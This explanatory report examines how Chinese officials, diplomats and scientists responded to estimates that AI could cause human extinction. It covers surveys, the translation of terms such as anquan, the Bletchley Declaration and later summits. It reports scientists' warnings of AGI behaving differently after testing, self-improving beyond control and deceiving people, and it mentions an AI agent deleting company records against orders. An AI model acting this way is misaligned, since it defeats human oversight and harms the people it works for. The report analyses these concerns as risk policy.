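# How Chinese officials and experts have received estimates that AI could cause human extinction

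## What are the extinction estimates, and how should Chinese official language be read?

An extinction estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of human control over the future. AI researchers had given such figures in surveys since 2016, but governments began to take them up only in 2023. China is the main competitor of the United States in advanced AI, so how it responds to the estimates affects what anyone can do about the risk. Its response is hard to determine from English sources alone. Some key Chinese words have no single English equivalent, and the same sentence carries different weight from the Party leadership than from a professor.

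### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). AI professors from Chinese universities also signed.

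The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* gives no probability of extinction. In the preamble, the organisers wrote that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously, and requiring signatories to agree on a figure would have hindered that. One signatory could put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and another at one in two. They agree on how the risk should rank among other priorities, and a government can accept or reject that ranking without estimating the probability.

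### What the surveys measured

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the usual reference for the odds of extinction. It surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. The survey took place in October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, so the opinions are now three years old. The paper was first made public in January 2024 and appeared in a journal in October 2025.

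All participants received a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume such machines will exist at some point and divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

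Each participant also received one of three questions about extinction. The plainest was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Another specified a cause, human inability to control advanced AI systems. The median answer was 10% for the question about control and 5% for the other two. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

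The version about control drew the highest answers, even though extinction through loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more probable than extinction by AI overall. Different people answered the different versions and the gap is modest, so respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves. Still, mentioning control seems to have made the danger easier to imagine.

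A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents gave 5% or more, not that one researcher in twenty expects extinction. The figure is a degree of belief, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, as an insurer would. It also combines two outcomes, the death of everyone and survival without any power over the future. 68% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

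People disagree about how far to trust such a number. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that questions in this form themselves promote the idea of extinction. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, replied in its *FAQ* on the method that four differently worded questions had produced similar answers. That rules out the possibility that a single phrase produced the result, but it does less to answer Scientific American's objection, because all four wordings mention extinction.

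Grace and colleagues cite evidence that wording can greatly affect estimates of existential risk from AI. In one experiment, members of the public gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on whether the researchers first showed them example odds of rare events. Technical training may protect AI researchers from swings that large, but nobody has shown that it does. Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part in their own survey. The team checked whether participants differed from those who didn't take part and found no sign of a difference large enough to change the results much. They also acknowledge that AI researchers are experts in AI but have no special record in forecasting.

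People who do have such a record give lower figures. In a 2022 exercise that Grace and colleagues summarise, the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong history of accurate predictions, put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. The AI experts in the same exercise said 3%. The published medians therefore range from 0.38% to 10%, depending on who was asked and how.

Some surveys quoted in this debate measure views on catastrophic risk rather than extinction. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a very large scale, which need not end humanity. An *existential risk* is a risk of extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. In a 2022 survey, 36% of computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That result shows how many of them considered such a catastrophe plausible,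 not how likely they thought extinction was.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers questioned in the newest survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. This is a policy preference, which a researcher might hold at a 1% chance of extinction, at a 50% chance, or for reasons unrelated to extinction, so it cannot replace the 5% estimate from 2023. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 which pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower one. The newer result suggests, but only weakly, that opinion has moved, because the two surveys asked very different questions.

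Meanwhile single researchers have named much higher odds. In September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views and made the numbers a subject for ordinary people. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of the figures then in circulation:

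- Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave more than 10% within the next decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no date attached.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, on the condition that no regulation or coordinated slowdown comes first.

These estimates can't be averaged because they cover different periods, and Williams's figure is a forecast of what happens if governments do nothing, so it is partly an argument for government action. An official in any country who wanted to act on an extinction estimate would first have to choose which one to use.

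### The Chinese words

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security." Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that this often blurs the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests in English with a much broader set of Chinese concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to the policing of politically sensitive content. He writes "safety/security" when the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

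Whether *anquan* is translated as "security" or "safety" affects how English readers understand a Party meeting that Xi Jinping chaired on 30 May 2023, the day of the extinction statement. The Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) quoted two Chinese outlets on the meeting. Xinhua, the state news agency, said it discussed the "security governance" of internet data and AI, while the *Beijing Youth Daily* said it called for ensuring "the safety, reliability and ability to control AI". Both "security" and "safety" here translate *anquan*. An English reader of the Xinhua line, which also mentions political security, will think of censorship and hostile forces, but would think of dangerous machines if the phrase were "safety governance".

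*Controllability* (可控, *kekong*) is the official requirement that AI stay under control, but it is not clear from the word alone whether the speaker means control by the state or people's ability to control the system itself. A state can have full command of its AI industry while its engineers cannot reliably stop a particular model, and the reverse is also possible. Senior Party leaders have for years used the stock phrase that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan judges from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control over AI more than technical safety. Then, in September 2021, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms calling for AI to always be under *human* control.

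*Loss of control* (失控, *shikong*) means AI acting outside effective human oversight, and Chinese frameworks have named it as a risk since 2024. The term covers both brief failures, such as an AI agent deleting a company's records against orders, and the kind that the 2023 survey question concerned, from which humanity never recovers. An official who lists *shikong* as a risk is therefore naming a mechanism that could lead to extinction without saying how severe the result might be. The same frameworks distinguish *inherent* risks (内生), which arise from the AI system itself, from *derivative* risks (衍生, also translated "secondary"), which its use creates for society.

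*Development and security* is the Party's formula that growth and security must advance together, with neither sacrificed to the other. The word for security is again *anquan*. Scholars and policy advisers often invoke an older Party saying that Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Anyone who takes the saying seriously will count a slowdown in AI research as a security risk and weigh it against whatever risk the slowdown removes. A Chinese planner and the researchers of the November 2026 survey therefore start from somewhat different positions, even before they consider probabilities.

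### Who is speaking

Some Chinese texts on AI commit more of the Party and state than others. The order below, from most authority to least, is a rule of thumb.

| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee resolution | The Party leadership as a body | Sets direction for the whole state; often gives AI a clause and no definition |
| Leader's speech | Xi Jinping or another top leader | Officials repeat it and act on it; a speech to foreigners may also serve diplomacy |
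| Article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal | The author, and editors who answer to the Central Committee | The byline decides: a leader's article ranks with a speech, a scholar's is a view the Party is willing to print |
| Ministry rule | One regulator, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Companies must obey it, within that regulator's field |
| Standards-body framework | The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260 | Detailed on risks; guidance more than law |
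| Spokesperson's remark | Usually the foreign ministry | The government's line that day, often in answer to a foreign journalist |
| State newspaper | Its editors, under Party supervision | *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's own paper, outweighs the rest; a commentary is still not a policy |
| Individual scholar | The scholar | Commits nobody else |

Authority in this sense is different from legal force. A CAC rule can impose fines, while a Central Committee resolution does not. The early CAC rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations", which Sheehan reports were meant to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. A binding rule that mentions *anquan* may therefore have nothing to do with extreme risk. Less authoritative sources also tend to give more detail, so readers may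 be tempted to interpret a vague clause from the leadership through a professor's longer writing.

The phrase about human control shows why the rank of whoever issues a statement matters. Sheehan describes the 2021 norms as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily reflect the views of the Party leadership. In October 2023 Xi, the Party's general secretary, endorsed almost the same wording when he introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative.

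Scholars come last in the table, but they still have influence. According to Sheehan, senior academics in China often have a stronger voice in policy than their American counterparts because they fill the government's advisory bodies, while company executives are less outspoken than in the United States. Scholars' warnings are good evidence of what officials have heard, but only a text from higher up the table can show whether officials agreed.

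### Three framings and a number

What a writer or speaker presents as being at stake is the best guide to how they have received the estimates.

A speaker uses an **extinction framing** when they say that AI could cause human extinction or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. General talk of grave danger or "extreme risk" does not count.

In a **controllability framing**, the concern is whether humans keep control of AI systems. The speaker asks for oversight, a way to shut a system down, or for humans to keep making the decisions, and does not have to say what would happen otherwise.

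A speaker using a **development-security framing** wants to balance AI risk against other concerns, such as economic growth, social stability and national sovereignty, and may regard falling behind as the worse danger.

A text can fall into more than one of these categories. The survey question about human inability to control AI combines extinction with controllability. At the May 2023 Party meeting, the reported demand for the "ability to control AI" falls under controllability, while Xi's call for a "new pattern of development with a new security architecture" falls under development and security. Xinhua also reported the line that China must be ready for "worst-case and extreme scenarios". This line was about national security in general, though it sounds like an answer to the extinction statement of the same day. Neither quoted account of the meeting mentions human survival.

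However a text frames the risk, it may also cite or use a probability. Citing a probability means repeating it, perhaps only to dismiss it, while using one means reasoning from it, for example by arguing that a 5% chance of extinction justifies a costly precaution. A text can also discuss extinction without giving a number, as the Center for AI Safety's sentence does, so the absence of numbers is weak evidence of indifference. An official who speaks only of control may privately fear extinction or may never have considered it. Readers can't tell which from the wording alone, but they can sometimes tell from what the state funds, requires and forbids.

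## How did Beijing respond in 2023, and what did it sign at Bletchley?

Between May and November 2023, the Party's security commission, China's ambassador to the United Nations and a vice minister all spoke about the risks of AI, and the government joined a declaration at Bletchley Park that mentions catastrophic harm. The official texts and the published reports of the vice minister's speech do not mention human extinction or give any probability. Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist, warned the UN Security Council of extinction, but he was briefing it as an expert, not on behalf of the government.

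### The commission meeting of 30 May

The Party meeting Xi chaired on the day of the extinction statement was the first session of the National Security Commission in the leadership's current term. Premier Li Qiang and two other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, attended as his deputies. The commission's readouts guide the whole security apparatus, so it matters how much of this one concerned AI.

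*Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), Xinhua's official English version, mentions AI only in half a sentence on "security governance". The other half calls for safeguarding political security. The meeting then called for a system to monitor risks to national security as a whole and give early warning of them. The commission also adopted two documents, one on the warning system and one on explaining national security to the public.

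The timing makes it doubtful that the Party's statement was a response to the warning from scientists and technology executives, as the Associated Press suggested by writing that it "followed" the warning. Xinhua's *习近平主持召开二十届中央国家安全委员会第一次会议* (2023), the Chinese readout, puts the meeting in the afternoon of 30 May, Beijing time. In San Francisco, where the Center for AI Safety is based, that was between 9 p.m. on 29 May and about 3 a.m. on 30 May. The commission may have met before anyone in China could read the warning. Even if the warning came out first, officials would have needed to prepare an agenda and two policy documents well in advance.

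The readout lists AI beside political security and internet data, which suggests an older Party concern with information and social order. The commission may also have had that spring's general alarm about AI in mind. In March more than 1,000 researchers and technologists had called for a six-month pause in AI development, and ChatGPT had been in the news for half a year.

The meeting also called for a "deep integration of development and security". Xinhua's English readout supports this framing but does not include the *Beijing Youth Daily*'s line about the ability to control AI.

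### Two Chinese speakers at the Security Council

Seven weeks later, on 18 July, the Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. Three people briefed it before the member states spoke: UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Jack Clark of the American AI company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Zeng, who had signed the extinction statement in May, told the Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term, but he gave no probability. According to the United Nations' official summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, he said there is a near-term risk because "we haven't found a way to protect ourselves from AI's utilization of human weakness", and a long-term risk because nobody has given a superintelligence any practical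 reason to protect humans. He did not think that existing systems were truly intelligent, because they process information without understanding it. The near-term danger he described therefore does not depend on machines becoming more intelligent than people. He asked the Council to consider a working group on AI and said that humans must always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons.

The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, printed his remarks the next day, according to the references in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. The memo is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to coordinate on AI risk. The authorities were evidently willing to let a Chinese scientist's extinction warning appear in the state press, though that doesn't mean they agreed with it.

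Ambassador Zhang Jun, who spoke next for the government, thanked Zeng and Clark for insights that "can help us better understand and handle issues related to AI", but neither repeated nor disputed what Zeng had said about extinction. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) began with familiar worries about privacy, false information, inequality, jobs and terrorists. He then said that AI's effects "may exceed human cognitive boundaries" and that the world must keep the technology from becoming "a runaway wild horse".

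His second principle, "safety and controllability", was more concrete. He said countries should ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that machines do not kill autonomously. They should test AI systems throughout their life cycle so that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". He also asked leading technology companies not to develop technologies that could do serious harm.

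A stop button is only useful for a system that might otherwise keep running, so Zhang must have meant human control over machines, not just state control over the companies that make them. That puts the passage in the controllability framing. He did not say what would happen if the button failed. His words are consistent with an outcome as bad as extinction, but also with a lethal accident involving an autonomous weapon, which he had just mentioned.

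The rest of the speech uses the development-security framing. Zhang said that whether AI turns out good or evil depends partly on "how we balance development and security". He demanded equal access to AI for developing countries and accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" to preserve its technological hegemony. Near the end he promised that China would "continue to prioritize development". MIRI's excerpt quotes the passages on the wild horse and the stop button at length but omits the complaint about hegemony, which makes the speech seem much more purely about safety than it was. The United Nations' summary omits both the horse and the button, and so understates the speech's concern with safety.

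Other governments did not raise extinction either. In the same summary, the British foreign secretary spoke of weapons and disinformation, and the American delegate spoke of misinformation and cyberattacks. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister went further than all three, warning of "catastrophic outcomes". It was therefore ordinary for a diplomat in July 2023 not to mention extinction, as Zhang did not, and he spoke more specifically about control than the American or British speaker.

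### The Global AI Governance Initiative

On 18 October Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Chinese foreign ministry explained it the same day in its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which describes the risks of AI as "hard-to-predict". Five days later Zhang Jun sent the text to the UN Secretary-General with a letter, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), asking for it to be circulated as a General Assembly document. In 2025 Beijing submitted the Chinese original to a UN panel as its *Contribution by China* (2025). Because Xi announced the Initiative himself and Beijing was still using it two years later, it is better evidence of the official position than a single speech at the UN.

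The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) states in its official English text that the governance of AI "bears on the future of humanity". This could be mistaken for a reference to extinction, but it asserts only that AI governance matters to everyone. The Chinese word translated as "future" is *mingyun* (命运), which means "fate" or "destiny", and Xinhua later translated the same phrase as "the fate of all of humanity", which in English sounds like a question of survival. The same word appears in the next paragraph of the Initiative as part of Xi's standard diplomatic slogan about a "community with a shared future for mankind", which Chinese diplomats use for trade and development as readily as for danger.

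The passage on control is less ambiguous. Under the Initiative, research and development organisations should make AI more explainable and predictable, improve their data, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The same paragraph proposes testing systems according to their level of risk. Elsewhere the ministry uses the older stock word "controllable", in a list with "secure", "reliable" and "equitable". That word is vaguer than the call for human control, which overlaps with what researchers fear.

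Most of the text is about how AI and influence over it should be distributed among countries. The ministry says countries should put "equal emphasis on development and security", and that all of them, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries, "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, and the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs. It supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, where developing countries would have a larger voice.

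The passage on coercive measures is clearly aimed at American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, more likely those imposed in 2022 than the latest ones. The US Department of Commerce tightened the limits on 17 October, one day before Xi's speech. As with the meeting of 30 May, the dates alone prove little, because a text of this length is unlikely to have been written overnight.

### Wu Zhaohui at Bletchley Park

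The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, criticised him for inviting China. Sunak argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology, who shared the stage with US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo at the opening session.

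Wu mostly repeated the Initiative. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes him as saying, "We should ensure that AI always remains under human control." His calls for a "people-centred approach", for testing based on levels of risk, and for AI technology that helps to prevent AI risks also come almost word for word from the Initiative. So do his remarks, reported for Reuters by Coulter, Sandle and James, on the "equal rights" of countries to develop AI and on sharing it "on open source terms". The speech shows what Beijing had decided to say before Bletchley, but adds little about how Beijing received the British warnings about frontier AI.

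Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, heard two points of dispute with the United States in the speech. According to Henshall (2023), *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Drexel thought Wu's remark on equal rights alluded to the chip controls. Drexel added that Wu defended open release as some in the West were turning against it, for fear that anyone could misuse the most powerful models. China benefits from open release. But publishing a model dangerous enough to threaten humanity would be hard to reconcile with keeping it under human control, and Wu does not appear to have addressed this.

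To other audiences Wu spoke mostly about growth. At a conference in Beijing that summer he had suggested that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. At the China Development Forum in March 2024 he called the integration of AI with the economy an important and constant goal of the government, according to the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024). A science minister can be expected to promote science, so these remarks do not make his words at Bletchley insincere, but they do suggest that his ministry paid less attention to controlling AI than to growth.

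### The text of the Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which China joined on 1 November, has stronger language about harm than the Initiative or either Chinese speech. After discussing the benefits of AI and risks such as bias and loss of privacy, the governments turn to "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models and some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. They see "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in these models' most significant capabilities.

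The word "catastrophic" sets no upper limit on the harm, but the sentence does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". It also gives no figure, and "potential" does not commit anyone to a view on how likely the harm is. As with the extinction statement, governments with very different estimates of the risk could agree to it.

The governments trace the substantial risks to two possible sources, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to. The quoted phrase is a mild but recognisable description of the worry that a system might pursue something else and resist correction. The governments say the risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where human attackers could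 use AI to cause a catastrophe without any loss of control over the AI.

| Text | Gravest outcome named | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| Commission readout, 30 May | "Worst-case and extreme-case scenarios" for national security in general | Development and security |
| Zeng Yi's briefing, 18 July | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Zhang Jun's speech, 18 July | "Risks beyond human control"; machines that kill autonomously | Controllability, development and security |
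| Global AI Governance Initiative, October | "Unpredictable risks" | Development and security, with a clause on human control |
| Wu Zhaohui's speech, 1 November | None in the published reports | Development and security, with a sentence on human control |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Controllability, with language on innovation and development |

The Chinese government accepted the word "catastrophic" in a declaration it signed with 27 other countries, but did not use it in the Initiative, which it wrote alone. Chinese officials may have thought the claim true but seen no advantage in making it themselves, or they may have thought the word harmless and wanted to take part in the summit. The 2023 texts fit both explanations.

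Published counts of the participants vary. The official list has 28 countries and the European Union. Henshall's figure of 29 countries includes the EU as a country. MIRI's figure of 30 matches the total only if it also counts the EU as a country and includes New Zealand, which joined in October 2024. The list is headed "the countries represented" and has no signatures, although newspapers widely reported that governments had signed.

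### What the signature committed China to

In signing the Bletchley Declaration, China agreed to a description of the risk and to further talks. The firmest promises are to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, keep up a global dialogue and meet again in 2024. Countries resolve to identify and understand the risks and "as appropriate act". They will build "respective risk-based policies", while accepting that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The Declaration sets no capability limit at which a developer must stop, and it includes no inspections or penalties. Under the Declaration, developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but governments only encourage them to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities.

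China, the United States and Britain could all honour the Bletchley Declaration without changing any domestic rules, so China's signature is a poor test of whether Beijing took catastrophic risk less seriously than other governments did.

A more demanding statement, on testing AI models, came out on the second day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists its supporters as ten governments, the European Union, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither China nor any Chinese company is on the list. China may not have refused to sign, because the hosts had planned the second day for a small group of political leaders and executives, and India, Brazil and most of the other countries at the summit are also missing.

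Analysts whom Henshall interviewed disagreed about what the signature meant for cooperation with Washington. Drexel thought that the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China through its chip controls, and that Beijing usually puts its rivalry with America ahead of shared problems. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Washington and Moscow negotiated while they were enemies. The treaty shows that rivals can cooperate on a narrow danger. But the Declaration, unlike the treaty, places no restrictions on states, so Bletchley provides almost no evidence on whether China would accept a burdensome limit.

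*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. It concludes that the presence of senior Chinese figures at the Bletchley summit, and among the signatories of the extinction statement, legitimised AI safety as a possible policy priority, though one secondary to economic growth. Scholars who wanted to raise extreme risks could now cite the declaration their own government had signed.

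### The summit as Chinese readers saw it

Xinhua, the official news agency, presented Bletchley as a success for Chinese diplomacy. Its article *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the delegation promoted the Initiative, asked for a larger role for developing countries and called for equal emphasis on development and security. The article does not mention the Declaration or catastrophic harm. Xinhua filed it on the summit's first day, so haste may explain part of the omission. But five days later, the state-owned *China Daily* was still making the same case in *China's AI initiative serves common good* (2023), quoting Elon Musk's remark to Sunak that a summit without China would be "pointless".

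Chinese readers could learn about the Declaration elsewhere. The Shanghai news site The Paper wrote a long report, which the *Global Times* website, Huanqiu, republished as *首个全球性AI声明* ("The first global AI statement"). The headline mentioned China's signature, and the report said the participants agreed that AI poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity. It also cited American media as saying that the Declaration acknowledges a theoretical "extinction-level" threat, a claim that goes beyond the text. The same report covered a statement that Chinese and Western scientists had issued days before the summit, warning of a threat to human survival. Editors in China were evidently free to print the word "extinction" when writing about a document their government had just joined, so censorship alone can't explain why officials avoided the word.

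The passage on control lost much of its meaning when another article translated it. In the *Global Times* article *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止"智能叛变"?*, Cui and Chen (2023) asked whether the Declaration could prevent an AI "mutiny". They translated "unintended issues of control" as a phrase closer to "unintentional control" (无意识控制), and did not use *shikong*, the usual term for loss of control. Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, then explained the phrase as AI "hallucination", in which a model produces false statements that people believe. This explanation reduced the most alarming idea in the Declaration to a problem of accuracy, though Yao still wanted developers to align AI with human values from the start.

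Among the other experts in the article, Huang Xiaoqing, the founder of a robotics company, wanted firewalls to ensure that no robot can ever harm a person. Liang Huaixin, a scholar of international relations, observed that the world still lacked binding rules that all sides accept, and listed Western control of AI platforms among the problems such rules should address. Zeng Yi, who had warned of extinction and attended the summit, hoped that at least 40 countries would come to the next one and said that only the UN was suited to truly inclusive governance. The Chinese government, which had avoided the word "extinction", fully agreed with him about the UN.

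### Seoul and Paris

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which three Chinese firms have signed. Signatories promise to be open, to do safety research, and to define thresholds at which a risk becomes critical. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, finds that the Seoul text emphasises such thresholds more than the voluntary commitments that 17 Chinese firms endorsed at home in December 2024. Setting a threshold means deciding how much risk is too much, so it is one of the few points at which a probability could enter policy. But the Seoul commitments are voluntary and the firms made them on their own behalf, so they are not evidence of the Chinese government's view.

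Beijing sent a more senior official to the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025. It had sent a vice minister to Bletchley, but Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, one of the 24 members of the Politburo, went to Paris as Xi's special representative. China and more than 60 others signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain declined. Concordia AI describes the statement as mainly a case for AI development, with safety and trust as conditions for its benefits, and judges that the summit produced no concrete safety protocols like those from Bletchley and Seoul.

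China sent its most senior summit delegate to Paris, where catastrophe received the least attention. Paris suited the development-security framing better than Bletchley had, which may be why Beijing valued it more. The delegate's rank could also reflect better relations with France than with Britain, or the chance to look cooperative while Washington stood aside.

Catastrophic risk did come up in Paris, at the edges of the official programme. At a side event, Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they presented as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded after Bletchley. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and one of the association's leading figures, spoke elsewhere in the city about "future AI risks" in a time of "technological explosion". In *Fu Ying's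 Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit* she also defended open-source AI, as Wu had, arguing that outsiders can find its flaws sooner.

Singer and colleagues believe that many of the people behind CnAISDA are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but the government backs it mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. The association's structure in mid-2025 supported that judgement. It represented China abroad and advised the government but, unlike the British and American institutes, showed few signs of testing models itself. Several of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had already run such tests, for example on whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. No Chinese developer had to submit a model to the association before release.

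## What do Chinese scientists say about extinction, and do they give numbers?

CnAISDA grew out of worries that a small group of Chinese scientists began to voice in the late 2010s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Today, scientists who run state-backed laboratories and advise the government speak openly about AI escaping human control. Other Chinese experts think the danger is remote, or would address unemployment and biased algorithms first. Scientists who warn of catastrophe usually explain how it could happen, such as through AI deceiving people or improving itself, but don't give a probability.

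### Who signed the letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Zeng Yi signed its letter, and so did Huang Tiejun, a Peking University computer scientist who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, a non-profit laboratory with state backing. In May Zeng also signed the extinction statement, as did Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University and was formerly president of the search company Baidu. That year Zhang compared AI with nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium and radium.

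Huang's signature shows only that he wanted a slowdown in 2023, whereas Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin put their names to the word "extinction".

Two other senior figures, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, raised the risk of extinction in a paper they wrote with Hinton, Bengio and others, which *Science* published in May 2024. Yao is a Tsinghua professor and China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Xue chairs the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. They and their co-authors warned that unchecked AI could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity", as Sheehan reports, and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A week later Tsinghua's school of public policy, which evidently saw the warning as good publicity, posted a Chinese translation under a headline celebrating Xue's part in a "blockbuster" article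 (*我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章*, 2024).

### Gao Wen and the intelligence explosion

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), published before ChatGPT's release, contains the most detailed early Chinese argument. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to do all kinds of intellectual work. Huang was one of its seven authors, as was Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and who, as of 2024, was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI.

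They argue that humans can control the first version of an AGI, but that through recursive self-improvement it may redesign itself faster than humans can follow, until it far exceeds their understanding. Nobody could then be sure it would keep obeying orders. Early testing doesn't solve the problem, because an AGI can analyse its situation and behave differently once circumstances change. If such an "intelligence explosion" occurs, they conclude, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

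Much of this comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), including the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a system stops cooperating. The remedies are less convincing. Liu and colleagues want an AGI that serves people passively and does not learn on its own initiative, but they also recommend building it on methods for "learning to learn". They call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give a machine human values, but say a paragraph later that reproducing the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult. The paper is good evidence that leading Chinese scientists knew the argument for extreme risk and took it seriously, though it contains little that an engineer could use.

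The paper, which is about machines escaping human control, appeared in a Chinese Academy of Engineering journal as part of a series on AI *anquan* and "independent controllability" (自主可控). "Independent controllability" usually means freedom from dependence on foreign technology.

"Inevitably catastrophic" applies only if an intelligence explosion happens and nobody has taken precautions, so it doesn't mean the probability of catastrophe is near 100%. To get an extinction estimate from it, a reader would also need the chance of an explosion, the chance that precautions fail, and the chance that the catastrophe kills or permanently disempowers everyone. Gao and his co-authors give none of these. Sheehan reports that Gao described AGI as a distant possibility at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. That is consistent with the warning, which is about what would follow an explosion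 and not how likely or how soon one is.

At the same conference, according to Concordia AI, Gao sorted the risks of AGI into technical flaws, dangers that come with the technology's advance, and ethical problems. The list is broader than the one in 2021, and the explosion is at most one item on it.

### Yao and Zeng on superintelligence

Yao spent his career on the theory of computation, where a researcher can often prove what an algorithm will do. In July 2025 he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AGI was arriving faster than expected and that safety mattered more because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). A month earlier he had warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and had spoken of "existential risks".

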